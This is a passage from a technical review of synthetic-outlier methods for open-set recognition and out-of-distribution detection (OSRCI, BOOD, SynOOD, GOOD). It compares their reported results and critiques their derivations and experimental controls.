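| CIFAR+10 | 81.6% | 81.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5% | 79.6% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7% | 57.6% | 58.0% | 58.6% |

OpenMax is an earlier method that doesn't use synthetic outliers. It measures how far an image's features lie from each class's average and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances in the training data. If an image is unusually far from a class's average, OpenMax lowers that class's score.

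Gradient search has the best average on every dataset, but the gains are small. On CIFAR-10 it beats the softmax threshold by 2.2 percentage points, while the standard deviation across splits is 3.8 points for both methods. If the five results of each method are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The SVHN result is more convincing, with a gain of 2.4 points and a standard error of about 0.8. Much of the spread may come from some splits being harder than others. Comparing the methods split by split would then be more precise, but the paper gives only averages and standard deviations. On TinyImageNet, no method does much better than random guessing.

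Accuracy on the known classes also rose, from 80.1% to 82.1% on CIFAR-10. This eases the concern that outliers harm ordinary classification, but it also suggests that extra training could explain the gains. The new classifier starts from the old one's weights and trains further, while the softmax baseline gets no further training. A fairer control would continue training the old classifier without outliers.

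### Gradient search against latent mixing

The interpolation baseline is an early test of whether gradient search beats undirected mixing of latent codes. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. Its GAN takes random noise and a class code, which normally selects one class. To make outliers, Ge and colleagues mix several classes in the code, with weights that add up to 1. They keep the images that a classifier does not assign to the class with the largest weight, train on them as an extra class and then apply OpenMax.

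With the digits 2 to 7 as training data, some of the mixtures looked like 8s and 9s. On handwritten digits and symbols, the method detected unknown classes nearly 10 percentage points more accurately than OpenMax at the best threshold. On ImageNet photographs, Ge and colleagues saw no obvious improvement. The mixtures either looked unrealistic or collapsed into a single class.

Neal and colleagues considered this GAN out of date, so they rebuilt the method with their own encoder and generator. They encode two random training images x₁ and x₂, and decode a random point on the line between them:

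x_int = G(θE(x₁) + (1 − θ)E(x₂)), with θ drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

They keep images on which the classifier's confidence is below 0.5, until they have 6,400.

In the two-logit example, mixing the codes (3, 0) and (0, 3) only gives points on the path that loss ascent took, where the energy never exceeds −2.19. Gradient search on the energy can leave that path and lower both logits. The outliers it finds should be more useful if unknown images tend to have low logits for every class rather than similar logits for two.

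The results support this idea only weakly. Gradient search beats interpolation on all six datasets, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, but the methods also differ in filtering and scoring. Interpolation filters its images by confidence, whereas gradient search keeps them all. At test time, interpolation uses the Weibull scores of OpenMax, and gradient search uses the difference between probabilities. The choice of score can matter as much as the outliers. On CIFAR-10, OpenMax beats the softmax threshold by 1.8 points with the same network. Neal and colleagues did not test both sets of images with the same score, so the comparison does not isolate the gradient's contribution.

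### A well-trained classifier as the baseline

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) made the strongest challenge to these results in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained several open-set methods on the standard datasets and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. A method can therefore seem good at rejecting unfamiliar images only because its classifier is better trained.

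According to the public code, the models in the 2018 comparison trained for only 30 epochs. Vaze and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier for 100 epochs and, using softmax confidence, got an AUROC of 68.9% on TinyImageNet, compared with the 57.7% that Neal and colleagues had reported. This difference of 11.2 points is much larger than the 0.9 points that synthetic outliers had added.

They then trained for 600 epochs with stronger image augmentation and a better learning-rate schedule, and gave the final classifier of OSRCI similar improvements:

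| AUROC after improved training | Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | Ordinary classifier, largest logit | OSRCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 97.1% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| CIFAR+10 | 95.6% | 97.9% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR+50 | 94.0% | 96.5% | 90.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 82.7% | 83.0% | 62.6% |

Better training improved OSRCI by 17.3 points on CIFAR-10, far more than the outliers had originally added. But it improved the ordinary classifier even more, and OSRCI now scores lower than the ordinary classifier on every dataset. Using the largest logit as the score helps further, probably because it keeps the overall level of the logits, as the energy score does.

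This is strong evidence against the original method but weaker evidence against latent gradient search in general, because Vaze and colleagues improved only the last stage of OSRCI, and its outliers still came from a 2018 GAN design. The TinyImageNet result may be poor because a longer-trained classifier learns to recognise the GAN's artefacts instead of learning anything about unfamiliar classes, though the experiment does not test this. Hendrycks and colleagues saw something similar when their network memorised the statistics of noise.

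Generated outliers did better in a later method, ARPL, which learns a point in feature space for each class to represent everything outside that class. In results compiled by Vaze and colleagues for the same network design, adding generated "confusing samples" raised ARPL's AUROC on all six datasets, by 0.1 to 2.0 points. With improved training, however, ARPL with these samples performed almost the same on average as an ordinary classifier scored by its largest logit.

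A smaller re-run had more mixed results. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (Brignac and Mahalanobis, 2024) compared OSRCI with an ordinary classifier scored by its largest logit, using three runs of each. The ordinary classifier did better on CIFAR-10 (74.8% against 70.0%), TinyImageNet (62.9% against 57.3%) and, very slightly, MNIST. OSRCI did better by about 5 points on CIFAR+10 and 4 on CIFAR+50, and the two were nearly equal on SVHN. However, the networks were different, and the ordinary classifier scored much lower than it did for Vaze and colleagues, so it may not have been trained as well.

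*SphOR* (2025) still lists OSRCI's original score of 69.9% on CIFAR-10, next to 94.2% for the later method ConOSR. Vaze and colleagues got 87.2% from OSRCI by improving its last training stage, so most of that gap may have little to do with the methods themselves.

The 2018 paper's legacy also includes its benchmark, but Vaze and colleagues question what it measures. In CIFAR+10, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks may have to reject a bee. It could do so by detecting a new kind of object, or just by detecting unfamiliar colours and textures. Vaze and colleagues propose testing on unfamiliar bird species, car models and aircraft variants instead, where the known and unknown classes differ in more specific ways. On birds, an ordinary classifier's AUROC fell from 88.3% for the easier unknown species to 79.3% for those most like the known ones, where hard outliers should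 help most.

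## Pushing features across a class boundary: BOOD, 2025

Dream-OOD had a much better generator than the 2018 method but still chose its vectors by adding random noise. In *BOOD* (boundary-based out-of-distribution data generation), Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a sparsely populated region isn't necessarily near a boundary between classes, and they replace the noise with gradient steps.

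### Counting the steps to the boundary

BOOD starts by training an image encoder with the same loss as Dream-OOD, so that each image's feature vector lies close to the embedding of its class name. A feature's predicted class is the one whose name embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. For every training feature z of class y, the method then repeats the update

z := z + α · sign(∇L(z, y))

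where L is the classification loss and the sign function replaces each coordinate of the gradient with +1 or −1. Every coordinate therefore moves by exactly α, which is 0.015. The method counts the steps until the predicted class changes and gives up after 100. Some adversarial attacks apply the same update to pixels.

Signed steps avoid the slow start of ordinary loss ascent. In the two-logit example, the step sizes in ordinary ascent had to add up to about 11 before the point reached the class boundary. With signed steps, a total of 1.5 is enough. The search also stops when the label changes, so each feature gets as many steps as it takes to change its label.

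The number of steps, k, serves as a measure of distance to the boundary. For a straight boundary between two classes, it is exact up to rounding:

k ≈ d / α

where d is the smallest possible value of the largest change in any coordinate that would bring z to the boundary. With a hundred classes, the gradient combines the influence of all of them, so the path may miss the nearest boundary and k may be too high.

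The step count can also be coarse. The features have 768 coordinates, so each step has a Euclidean length of 0.015 · √768, or about 0.42. If the search starts from features of length 1, as the paper's notation suggests, many features would cross within a few steps and tie for the lowest count. But Liao and colleagues found that they needed a fairly high step limit to get most features across, which suggests that the features are longer in practice.

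The method keeps the 5% of features with the lowest counts as seeds, which gives 2,500 seeds from CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images. In the earlier example of a class centred on (3, 0), BOOD would favour the point (1, 0), which is near the boundary, and miss outliers like (5, 0) that the classifier is confidently wrong about.

As written, the algorithm also gives a count of 0 to any training feature that the classifier already assigns to the wrong class. It therefore selects these features first, even though some may come from ordinary images with wrong labels. They are probably rare if the encoder fits its training data well, but even a few hundred would be a significant share of the 2,500 seeds.

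### Crossing the boundary, and two steps more

Next, the method moves each seed with the same signed steps until its predicted class changes, then takes c more steps to make sure it has left its original class. Liao and colleagues tried values of c from 0 to 5 and got the best results with c = 2.

Because the search increases the classification loss rather than the energy, the classifier assigns the new point to another known class. For example, a feature from a photograph of a wolf might move to where the classifier predicts "fox". The image generated from it may still be a useful outlier if it shows something between a wolf and a fox, but the objective doesn't prevent the search from producing an ordinary fox.

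The two-logit example shows why a large c is risky. From the seed (3, 0), each signed step lowers the first logit and raises the second by the same amount. With a step size of 0.4, chosen here to keep the path short, the predicted class changes after four steps.

| Stage | Point | Probability of class 2 | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (3, 0) | 0.05 | −3.05 |
| Just across, c = 0 | (1.4, 1.6) | 0.55 | −2.20 |
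| c = 2 | (0.6, 2.4) | 0.86 | −2.55 |
| c = 4 | (−0.2, 3.2) | 0.97 | −3.23 |

With c = 4, the point is a false outlier. Its energy is lower than the seed image's, so the classifier scores it as a better example of a known class. Liao and colleagues saw a similar change in their images, which gradually turned into other classes or left the distribution altogether as c grew.

In 768 dimensions, a feature that crosses a class boundary does not necessarily land among the other class's members. If the gradient's coordinates vary like draws from a Gaussian, only about 64% of a signed step's squared length lies along the gradient. The rest lies in other directions, and some of it may carry the feature away from all the training data. This may be one reason why a method that pushes features toward another known class can produce useful outliers. The two-logit example has no such sideways movement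 because both coordinates of the gradient have the same size.

### From 2,500 vectors to 100,000 images

Stable Diffusion 1.4 turns the new vectors into images, as in Dream-OOD. The method generates 1,000 images per class, or 100,000 each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

For CIFAR-100, this means each vector produces 40 images on average. The search is deterministic, so images from the same vector differ only because Stable Diffusion starts from different random noise. The paper's reported storage of 7.32 MB supports the 40-image average, because it is the size of 2,500 vectors of 768 four-byte numbers. Dream-OOD's vectors take up 2.9 GB, which corresponds to about a million vectors.

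Finally, Liao and colleagues train a ResNet-34 on the real and generated images. They use cross-entropy plus the VOS outlier loss, in which a small network φ turns the energy into a probability of being ID. They weight the outlier loss by 2.5 on CIFAR-100 and by 1 on ImageNet-100.

### A large gain on CIFAR-100 and a small one on ImageNet-100

The table compares the FPR95 of BOOD with that of Dream-OOD, as Liao and colleagues report them.

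| ID data | OOD test set | Dream-OOD | BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 58.75% | 5.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 70.85% | 40.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 24.25% | 2.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN | 1.10% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 46.60% | 5.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | **Average** | **40.31%** | **10.67%** |
| ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist | 24.10% | 18.33% |
| ImageNet-100 | Places | 39.87% | 33.33% |
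| ImageNet-100 | SUN | 36.88% | 37.92% |
| ImageNet-100 | Textures | 53.99% | 51.88% |
| ImageNet-100 | **Average** | **38.76%** | **35.37%** |

On CIFAR-100, average AUROC also rose, from 90.15% to 97.42%. Accuracy on the known classes was 78.0%, about one point lower than when training without outliers. The standard deviation of the average FPR95 over three runs was about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Dream-OOD. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 gave nearly the same results as ResNet-34.

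BOOD's advantage on ImageNet-100 was only 3.4 points, and its FPR95 was slightly worse on SUN, a collection of scenes. Average AUROC barely changed (92.44% compared with 92.02%). BOOD still accepted more than half of the texture images, far more than NPOS did.

A difference in image processing could explain part of the CIFAR-100 gain. CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels wide, so Stable Diffusion's much larger images have to be shrunk to match. The NCIS experiments showed how much the resizing method alone can affect FPR95. Liao and colleagues do not say how they resized their images, and their Dream-OOD figures match those in the original paper, so BOOD and Dream-OOD may differ in more than their choice of vectors. NCIS, which uses random draws, did about as well as BOOD on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on ImageNet-100. BOOD's results therefore aren't evidence that a gradient search can achieve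 something random draws cannot.

Outliers near class boundaries should help most with near-OOD inputs. Liao and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-100 as the ID data and two difficult OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard. BOOD's average FPR95 was 64.9%, compared with 67.2% for Dream-OOD. AUROC rose by six points on SSB-hard (from 74.8% to 80.8%) but by only 0.3 on NINCO. These gains are modest, and a detector that accepts about 65% of OOD images is still poor. Both test sets contain images chosen to be difficult for classifiers trained on all thousand ImageNet classes, so many of them may not be close to any of the hundred classes used here.

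### How much the seeds and the ascent contribute

The internal comparisons on CIFAR-100 are more informative than the comparison with Dream-OOD because the rest of the pipeline presumably stays the same. The table combines two sets of experiments from the paper.

| Seeds | Change to the seeds | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest 5% | None | 99.61% | 7.83% |
| Random | Signed ascent across the boundary | 44.26% | 89.79% |
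| Not specified, probably closest 5% | Movement away from the class centre | 40.51% | 91.63% |
| Not specified, probably closest 5% | Gaussian noise | 18.99% | 95.04% |
| Closest 5% | Signed ascent across the boundary | 10.67% | 97.42% |

Gradient ascent from random seeds did no better than Dream-OOD's random noise. The same ascent from the seeds closest to the class boundary reduced FPR95 by more than three quarters. The gain therefore depends on combining ascent with seed selection.

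The starting point matters even though every search stops just past a boundary, and the two-logit example suggests why. A search from (3, 0) reaches the boundary at an energy of −2.19. A search from the closer seed (1, 0) reaches it at (0.5, 0.5), where the energy is −1.19. The closer seed leads to a less ID-like point because its logits started low. Distant seeds also take more signed steps, so they have more chance to drift in directions unrelated to the classes and decode into strange images that are easy to reject.

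The Gaussian noise result further complicates the argument for gradients. If those experiments used the selected seeds, noise around seeds near the boundary achieved 21 of the 30 points by which BOOD improved on Dream-OOD, and ascent added another 8. Seed selection would then be the larger contribution. An experiment with noise around random seeds would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

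Ascent still has a clear advantage over noise in this comparison, assuming that Liao and colleagues tuned both equally well. They don't give the size of the noise or how far they moved features from the class centres. A poor choice of distance could explain why moving away from the centre did so much worse than adding random noise. Or the direction itself may be bad, because it points away from the other classes when a feature is on the far side of its own class.

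Several other settings need tuning. Liao and colleagues tried keeping 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the features as seeds and found that a moderate share worked best. They suggest that too few seeds limit variety, while too many include features from well inside a class. The best c also depends on the step size α, because doubling α doubles the distance moved beyond the boundary. They do not describe a separate set of validation outliers for choosing these settings, so the choices may be partly fitted to the test sets. The seed and noise experiments cover only CIFAR-100, so it is unclear whether seed selection matters as much on ImageNet-100.

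### What an AUROC of 7.83% means

The strangest result, an AUROC of 7.83%, comes from decoding the selected features without moving them. It means the detector scored a random OOD image as more ID-like than a random ID image about 92% of the time. An ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier with the energy score gets an AUROC of 77.1%. Training on these images therefore taught the network to separate ID from OOD images quite well, but with the scores reversed. Flipping them would give an AUROC of 92.2%, higher than Dream-OOD's.

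The most likely cause is that the unmoved features decode into images of the known classes. For example, the network would be trained to give high energy to generated pictures of apples and low energy to the training photographs of apples. It could do both by memorising the training photographs or by learning the generator's artefacts. If it mainly memorises, it may treat a new photograph of an apple as an outlier, because the new photograph resembles the generated apples more than it resembles any memorised photograph. A house number resembles neither group, so it may get a lower energy than the apple.

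The design of the outlier loss may also contribute. The loss falls when φ(E) is high for ID images, but it doesn't require φ to decrease as the energy rises. Training could therefore produce a φ that increases with energy, giving the outliers low energy and the ID images high energy. A detector that used the raw energy at test time would then rate outliers as more in-distribution than ID images. Liao and colleagues do not discuss either explanation.

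Accuracy on the known classes stayed at 76.5%, only 2.5 points below that of the ordinary classifier. This is possible because softmax doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so training can distort the energy without changing many predicted labels. A developer who checked only the accuracy would hardly notice that outlier detection had failed. The experiment is an extreme case, since nearly every training outlier was probably false, and it doesn't show how much damage a small share of false outliers would do.

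### Computing costs and stated limitations

The search itself is cheap. Liao and colleagues give these approximate times for BOOD and Dream-OOD:

| Stage | Dream-OOD | BOOD |
|---|---|---|
| Training the encoder | 0.61 hours | 0.62 hours |
| Finding the outlier vectors | 0.05 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Generating the images | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Training the detector | 8.5 hours | 8.5 hours |
| Total | 16.66 hours | 16.72 hours |

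Replacing random noise with gradient steps doubles the time it takes to find the vectors, but adds only about three minutes to a process of nearly 17 hours. Total storage falls from 14.6 GB to 11.7 GB because the method keeps far fewer vectors. Images take up almost all of the remaining 11.7 GB.

Liao and colleagues name three limitations:

- Stable Diffusion may produce poor images if the ID data are very different from the data it was trained on. Medical scans would be a plausible example.
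- The classifier may misjudge features unlike any in its training data, so the search can stop too early or too late. The method relies on the classifier's predictions in exactly the region where they are least reliable.
- The settings are hard to tune. They suggest choosing c automatically.

An automatic rule might stop when the energy is highest instead of after a fixed number of steps. In the two-logit example, it would stop at the boundary.

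### No independent reproduction so far, and two criticisms

Later papers have repeated BOOD's results without testing them. Sun and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Empirical Support*, state that BOOD has no public official implementation, so they copy its published figures and leave it out of their ranking. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, list ImageNet-100 figures for BOOD that match the published ones to the second decimal. They leave BOOD out of their CIFAR-100 table, where their own best average FPR95 is 19.5%, well above BOOD's 10.7% (lower is better). In the BOOD paper itself, the full method has identical FPR95 and AUROC in the main results and the seed experiment, but its accuracy is 78.03% in one and 77.64% in the other. This small inconsistency doesn't cast much doubt on the detection results, but an independent run would be more useful than copying the published figures again.

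Sun and Liu criticise boundary crossing as a heuristic and warn that candidates in sparse regions can drift into another class. Their alternative, SBOG, adds random noise to isolated features and favours points that are costly to reach from the ID data, using the score

S(z) = −ε · log[(1/n) Σ_i exp(−d(z, z_i) / ε)]

where z_i are the n ID features, d is a distance and ε controls the smoothing. The score is high when a point is far from all the ID features. SBOG also requires each point to stay similar to the embedding of its original class. In a test of 250 top-ranked candidates, this requirement raised the share that matched the intended class from 38% to 82%. Those candidates came from random noise, so the result does not measure how often BOOD's ascent drifts. Staying close to the original class also has a cost, because the image may then still belong to it.

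SBOG's average FPR95 was 12.4% on CIFAR-100, slightly worse than BOOD's published result, but 15.3% on ImageNet-100, far better than BOOD's 35.4%. Sun and Liu did not run BOOD themselves, so differences in training may account for some of the gap. Still, SBOG uses random noise and no gradient search, and its much better result on the larger images makes it harder to argue that outliers have to come from gradient ascent.

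Gao and colleagues argue that a small change to a text-aligned vector can change the image unpredictably, producing either something far from the original class or something indistinguishable from it. Their examples come from Dream-OOD, but BOOD uses the same kind of vector and decodes it the same way. A vector two steps beyond the encoder's boundary may therefore still produce an ordinary image of the original class, and BOOD doesn't check the finished image with a classifier.

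## Steering a diffusion model with outlier scores: SynOOD and GOOD, 2025

Unlike BOOD, SynOOD and GOOD score the image itself with a classifier and use the gradient to guide generation. SynOOD changes the random noise from which the image starts, while GOOD adjusts the image slightly at every generation step.

### Noise, denoising steps and guidance

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes an image, or its compressed representation z₀, with Gaussian noise ε:

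z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from about 1 to about 0 as the step number t rises, so z_t ranges from a clean image to almost pure noise. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, for example, z_t is half the image plus 0.87 times the noise. A network takes z_t and a text prompt and outputs a prediction ε̂ of the noise. Solving the equation for z₀ then gives an estimate of the clean image:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

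To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and repeatedly moves to a slightly less noisy mixture:

z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε̂

Guidance uses the gradient of a separate score to change this process without retraining the diffusion model. In *Greed is Good*, Blasingame and Liu distinguish two families of gradient guidance and then unify them. Methods in the first family score the current estimate of the clean image and adjust the sample during denoising. Methods in the second generate the whole image, score it and backpropagate through every denoising step. GOOD belongs to the first family. SynOOD approximates the gradient used in the second by skipping most of the backward pass.

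### SynOOD: replacing the subject with its background

In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start from a photograph of a known class and try to replace its main subject with things from the background. The result should look much like the original without showing the class.

Li and colleagues first show the photograph to LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, and ask it to say in a few words what else is in the picture besides the named class. For a panda, the answers might be "bamboo", "tourist", "leaf" and "railing". These words become the prompt for an inpainting version of Stable Diffusion, which normally fills in a masked part of an image. Here the mask covers the whole photograph, so the model can repaint any part of it.

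The method compresses the photograph and adds noise to it, but only part of the way, so some of the layout and colour survives. After the denoising steps, a ResNet-50 classifier scores the decoded image x. The method updates the starting noise and generates the image again, for three rounds in total. The published update is

ε := ε − r · ∇_ε L, with L = m_out − τ · log Σ_i exp(g_i(x) / τ)

where g_i is the classifier's logit for class i, m_out is a constant, τ is a temperature and r is the step size. The 2018 method had a distance term to keep the image near its seed. SynOOD has none and relies on the limited noise and the small number of rounds.

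In the published examples, an hourglass becomes a scene with blue sky, clouds and vines, and lipsticks become flowers. A cheeseburger becomes a set of separate ingredients, which some people might still call a cheeseburger.

The background words can also lead to a false outlier, because the question to LLaVA excludes only the photograph's own class. For example, if the method replaces a lifeboat with the coast behind it, the new image may belong to ImageNet-1K's seashore class. Raising the energy should discourage such images, since the classifier would give a seashore a high logit, whereas lowering the energy would encourage them.

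### A shortcut through the denoising steps

Let z′ be the finished latent code, which the decoder turns into the image x, and let z_T be the noisy code from which denoising starts. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

∇_ε L = (∂L/∂x) · (∂x/∂z′) · (∂z′/∂z_T) · (∂z_T/∂ε)

The third factor covers all the denoising steps and is expensive to compute. Li and colleagues replace the last two factors with a constant ρ, a technique from earlier work on adversarial attacks:

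∇_ε L ≈ ρ · (∂L/∂x) · (∂x/∂z′)

The method therefore computes how the finished code should change and applies a rescaled version of that change to the starting noise. The product r · ρ is 10.

This gradient is approximate because the network has to separate noise from image, so its noise predictions depend on z_t. If the update adds a faint pattern to the starting noise, the network may predict that the pattern is noise, and denoising then removes it. The approximate gradient can then have the wrong size or direction. It would be exact if the predictions did not depend on z_t. Each denoising step would then only multiply a change in z_t by √(ᾱ_{t−1} / ᾱ_t), and the skipped factors would combine into a single number, √((1 − ᾱ_T) / ᾱ_T).

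Li and colleagues don't compare it with the exact gradient or report the energy of their images before and after the updates. They report that the loss converges quickly, but it is hard to tell how much the three rounds change the image beyond what repainting alone does.

### The sign of the published update

The second term of the published loss is the energy E, so L = m_out + E. Gradient descent on this loss lowers the energy and makes the image more ID-like, the opposite of the expected effect. In the two-logit example, one descent step of size 1 from (3, 0) to (3.95, 0.05) lowers the energy from −3.05 to −3.97, whereas energy ascent raised it to −2.16. The preprint and the conference version contain the same formulas.

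A misprint is the most likely explanation. Li and colleagues take m_out from the energy loss of Liu and colleagues, which penalises outliers through the term max(0, m_out − E). Gradient descent on this term raises the energy until it reaches m_out and then stops. That would fit the description of a loss that converges quickly and images that lie near the boundary. In the published formula, m_out does not affect the gradient, and the loss has no built-in stopping point. Li and colleagues also say that the updates gradually replace the main subject, which suggests that the images move away from the known class.

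The other possibility is that lowering the energy is meant to pull the image back towards the boundary. Repainting a photograph with background words may produce an image that is easy to reject, and lowering its energy would make it harder to reject. Botschen and colleagues deliberately move their synthetic outliers in this direction. However, Li and colleagues don't describe such a correction, and the published loss wouldn't stop the image at the boundary.

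The equations and text don't settle the question, but the sign in the released code would, so anyone implementing SynOOD from the paper should check it first. Because of the shortcut, the energy of the finished image may not rise even with the correct sign.

### Large gains on two test sets

SynOOD uses its images to improve NegLabel, a detector built on CLIP. NegLabel compares an image with the names of the known classes, Y, and with about 11,000 negative labels, Y⁻, which are dictionary terms outside those classes:

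S(x) = sim(x, Y) / (sim(x, Y) + sim(x, Y⁻))

Here sim is the sum of the CLIP similarities between the image and the labels in a set. A high score means the image is ID-like. The detector is prone to error when an unfamiliar image resembles a known class so closely that it matches the class name better than it matches any negative label.

Li and colleagues generate 50,000 outliers and use CLIP to give each one a negative label. They then train a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder to strengthen the match between outliers and their labels. Finally, they move the text features of about 5,500 negative labels closer to the outliers. Using more than 50,000 outliers made detection slightly worse, which they attribute to changing too many of the negative labels.

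The table shows FPR95 with ImageNet-1K as the ID data, except in the last row. CSP and AdaNeg are other CLIP-based detectors, both from 2024.

| OOD test set | NegLabel | CSP | AdaNeg | SynOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 1.54% | 0.59% | 1.57% |
| SUN | 20.53% | 13.66% | 9.50% | 20.46% |
| Places | 35.59% | 29.32% | 34.34% | 12.12% |
| Textures | 43.56% | 25.52% | 31.27% | 22.94% |
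| **Average** | **25.40%** | **17.51%** | **18.92%** | **14.27%** |
| **Average AUROC** | **94.21%** | **95.76%** | **96.66%** | **97.01%** |

The abstract gives improvements of 2.80 points in AUROC and 11.13 in FPR95, but these are relative to NegLabel. Compared with the best other method on each measure, SynOOD improves AUROC by 0.35 points and FPR95 by 3.2. The paper gives no standard deviations, so the AUROC gain in particular could be due to chance.

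Almost all of the improvement over NegLabel comes from Places and Textures. The result on SUN barely changed, even though SUN also consists of scenes, so it is hard to attribute the gain on Places to background words producing training images that look like scenes. FPR95 is higher on Places than on SUN for 18 of the 20 other methods in the paper's comparison, but much lower for SynOOD with all three CLIP networks that Li and colleagues tested. They don't explain the difference, so an independent run would be especially useful.

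SynOOD's gains were smaller on near-OOD inputs than on far-OOD inputs, although it generates its outliers for the near-OOD case. On ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and NINCO, average AUROC rose from NegLabel's 75.47% to 77.55%, and FPR95 fell from 74.7% to 71.7%. On far-OOD inputs, FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 17.1%. Training on images that look close to a known class to a person can mainly improve the detector's rejection of easier inputs.

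Four methods trained on all of ImageNet reached near-OOD AUROCs between 78.97% and 82.16%, higher than SynOOD's. Li and colleagues point out that SynOOD uses only 50,000 ImageNet photographs, while the other methods use over 1.2 million. That is a fair description of the fine-tuning data, but the ResNet-50 that scores the images was presumably trained on the full training set, and CLIP was trained on a far larger collection.

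Yoon (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, aims for similar outliers with a method called SONA. It guides different regions of an image differently, changing the meaningful content while keeping features irrelevant to the class, such as the background. Yoon reports a near-OOD AUROC of 87%, about 6 points above the baselines. The test conditions may differ from SynOOD's, so the results are not directly comparable.

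### The missing control for SynOOD's gradient

Li and colleagues compare their images with a simpler kind of outlier, which they generate by prompting a text-to-image diffusion model with a negative label. The table shows average FPR95, which is 25.40% without any fine-tuning.

| Synthetic images | Training the image layer only | Also adjusting the negative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Negative labels as prompts | 22.59% | 21.93% |
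| SynOOD | 17.29% | 14.27% |

The SynOOD images are clearly better for this detector, by 7.7 points in the full method. But unlike the simpler images, they start from an ID photograph, use background words as prompts, and go through the gradient updates, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradient contributes.

Starting from a photograph could plausibly explain most of the gain. The outlier shares some composition, lighting and colours with the ID data, so the detector can't rely on these cues to reject it. Repainting the same photographs with the same prompts but r = 0 would isolate the gradient's contribution. Reversing the sign of the update in another run would show whether its direction matters.

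The comparison of training schedules also needs checking. Training the image layer and the negative labels jointly gave an FPR95 of 19.41%, against 14.27% for training them separately. But the joint result has the same FPR95 and AUROC as the result given elsewhere in the paper for SynOOD with a smaller CLIP network. Both may come from the same run, in which case network size could account for some of the difference between joint and separate training.

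### GOOD: adjusting the image at every denoising step

In GOOD, Gao and colleagues give an unmodified Stable Diffusion model random noise and a prompt asking for a high-quality image of a known class. The prompt starts the search near that class, so GOOD doesn't need a seed image. As the image forms, an ordinary classifier trained on the ID data pushes it away from the class.

At each step, the method computes the estimate ẑ₀ of the clean image and an outlier score G for it. It then takes two gradients of the same score:

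Δ_t = ρ_t · ∇_{z_t} G(ẑ₀)

Δ₀ = μ_t · ∇_{ẑ₀} G(ẑ₀)

and adds both to the ordinary denoising step:

z_{t−1} = (ordinary step) + Δ_t / √α_t + √ᾱ_{t−1} · Δ₀

Here α_t = ᾱ_t / ᾱ_{t−1}, and ρ_t and μ_t set the guidance strength, which grows as the image becomes clearer. Gao and colleagues say the guidance works in pixel space, but Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed representation, so the gradient presumably also passes through the decoder.

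The two gradients differ because the first also passes through the noise-predicting network. By the chain rule, Δ_t contains an extra factor, the derivative of ẑ₀ with respect to z_t. If the network predicts the noise as well as possible, this factor is

∂ẑ₀/∂z_t = √ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t) · Cov(z₀ | z_t)

The covariance describes how much the clean images that could have produced z_t differ. If their variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, equally large gradients in those directions produce steps that differ by a factor of 100. Δ_t therefore favours changes that real images could show and suppresses most others, which should help to avoid the unnatural patterns that a plain gradient on pixels can produce. Δ₀ does not suppress those other changes, although later denoising steps may remove some of them.

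This protection is weaker in SynOOD because its shortcut leaves the denoising network out of the backward pass. The network still processes the updated noise in the next round, but the gradient doesn't account for which changes the network will preserve.

### One gradient from the logits, one from the features

GOOD uses two scores for G and generates a separate set of images with each. The first is the energy, the negative log partition function −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)). Its gradient with respect to the image is −Σ_k p_k · ∇f_k(x), as in any energy ascent.

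The second score is a distance in the classifier's feature space. Let h(x) be the feature vector of the image and u = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖ the same vector scaled to length 1. The score is the distance from u to its k-th nearest neighbour u_(k) among the ID features:

D_k(x) = ‖u − u_(k)‖

NPOS uses the same kind of distance to choose among random candidates, whereas GOOD follows its gradient. The paper gives this gradient as

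∇D_k(x) = (2 / ‖h(x)‖) · (u − u_(k)) · ∇h(x)

which pushes the feature vector directly away from the neighbour. The formula is not quite right. It belongs to the squared distance, and it ignores the fact that u always has length 1. The second error is small near the ID data. At a distance of 0.5, only about 6% of the squared length of u − u_(k) lies along u, where a change has no effect on the score. The first error changes the size of the steps, since the gradient of the squared distance shrinks as the neighbour gets closer. Software that differentiates D_k automatically would avoid both errors.

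GOOD's paper also has a sign error in an appendix formula, which equates exp(E) with Σ_k exp(f_k). That sum is actually exp(−E). In this case, however, the main text states that the method ascends the energy, and the results support it. As Gao and colleagues strengthened the guidance, the generated images' energies moved further from those of ID images.

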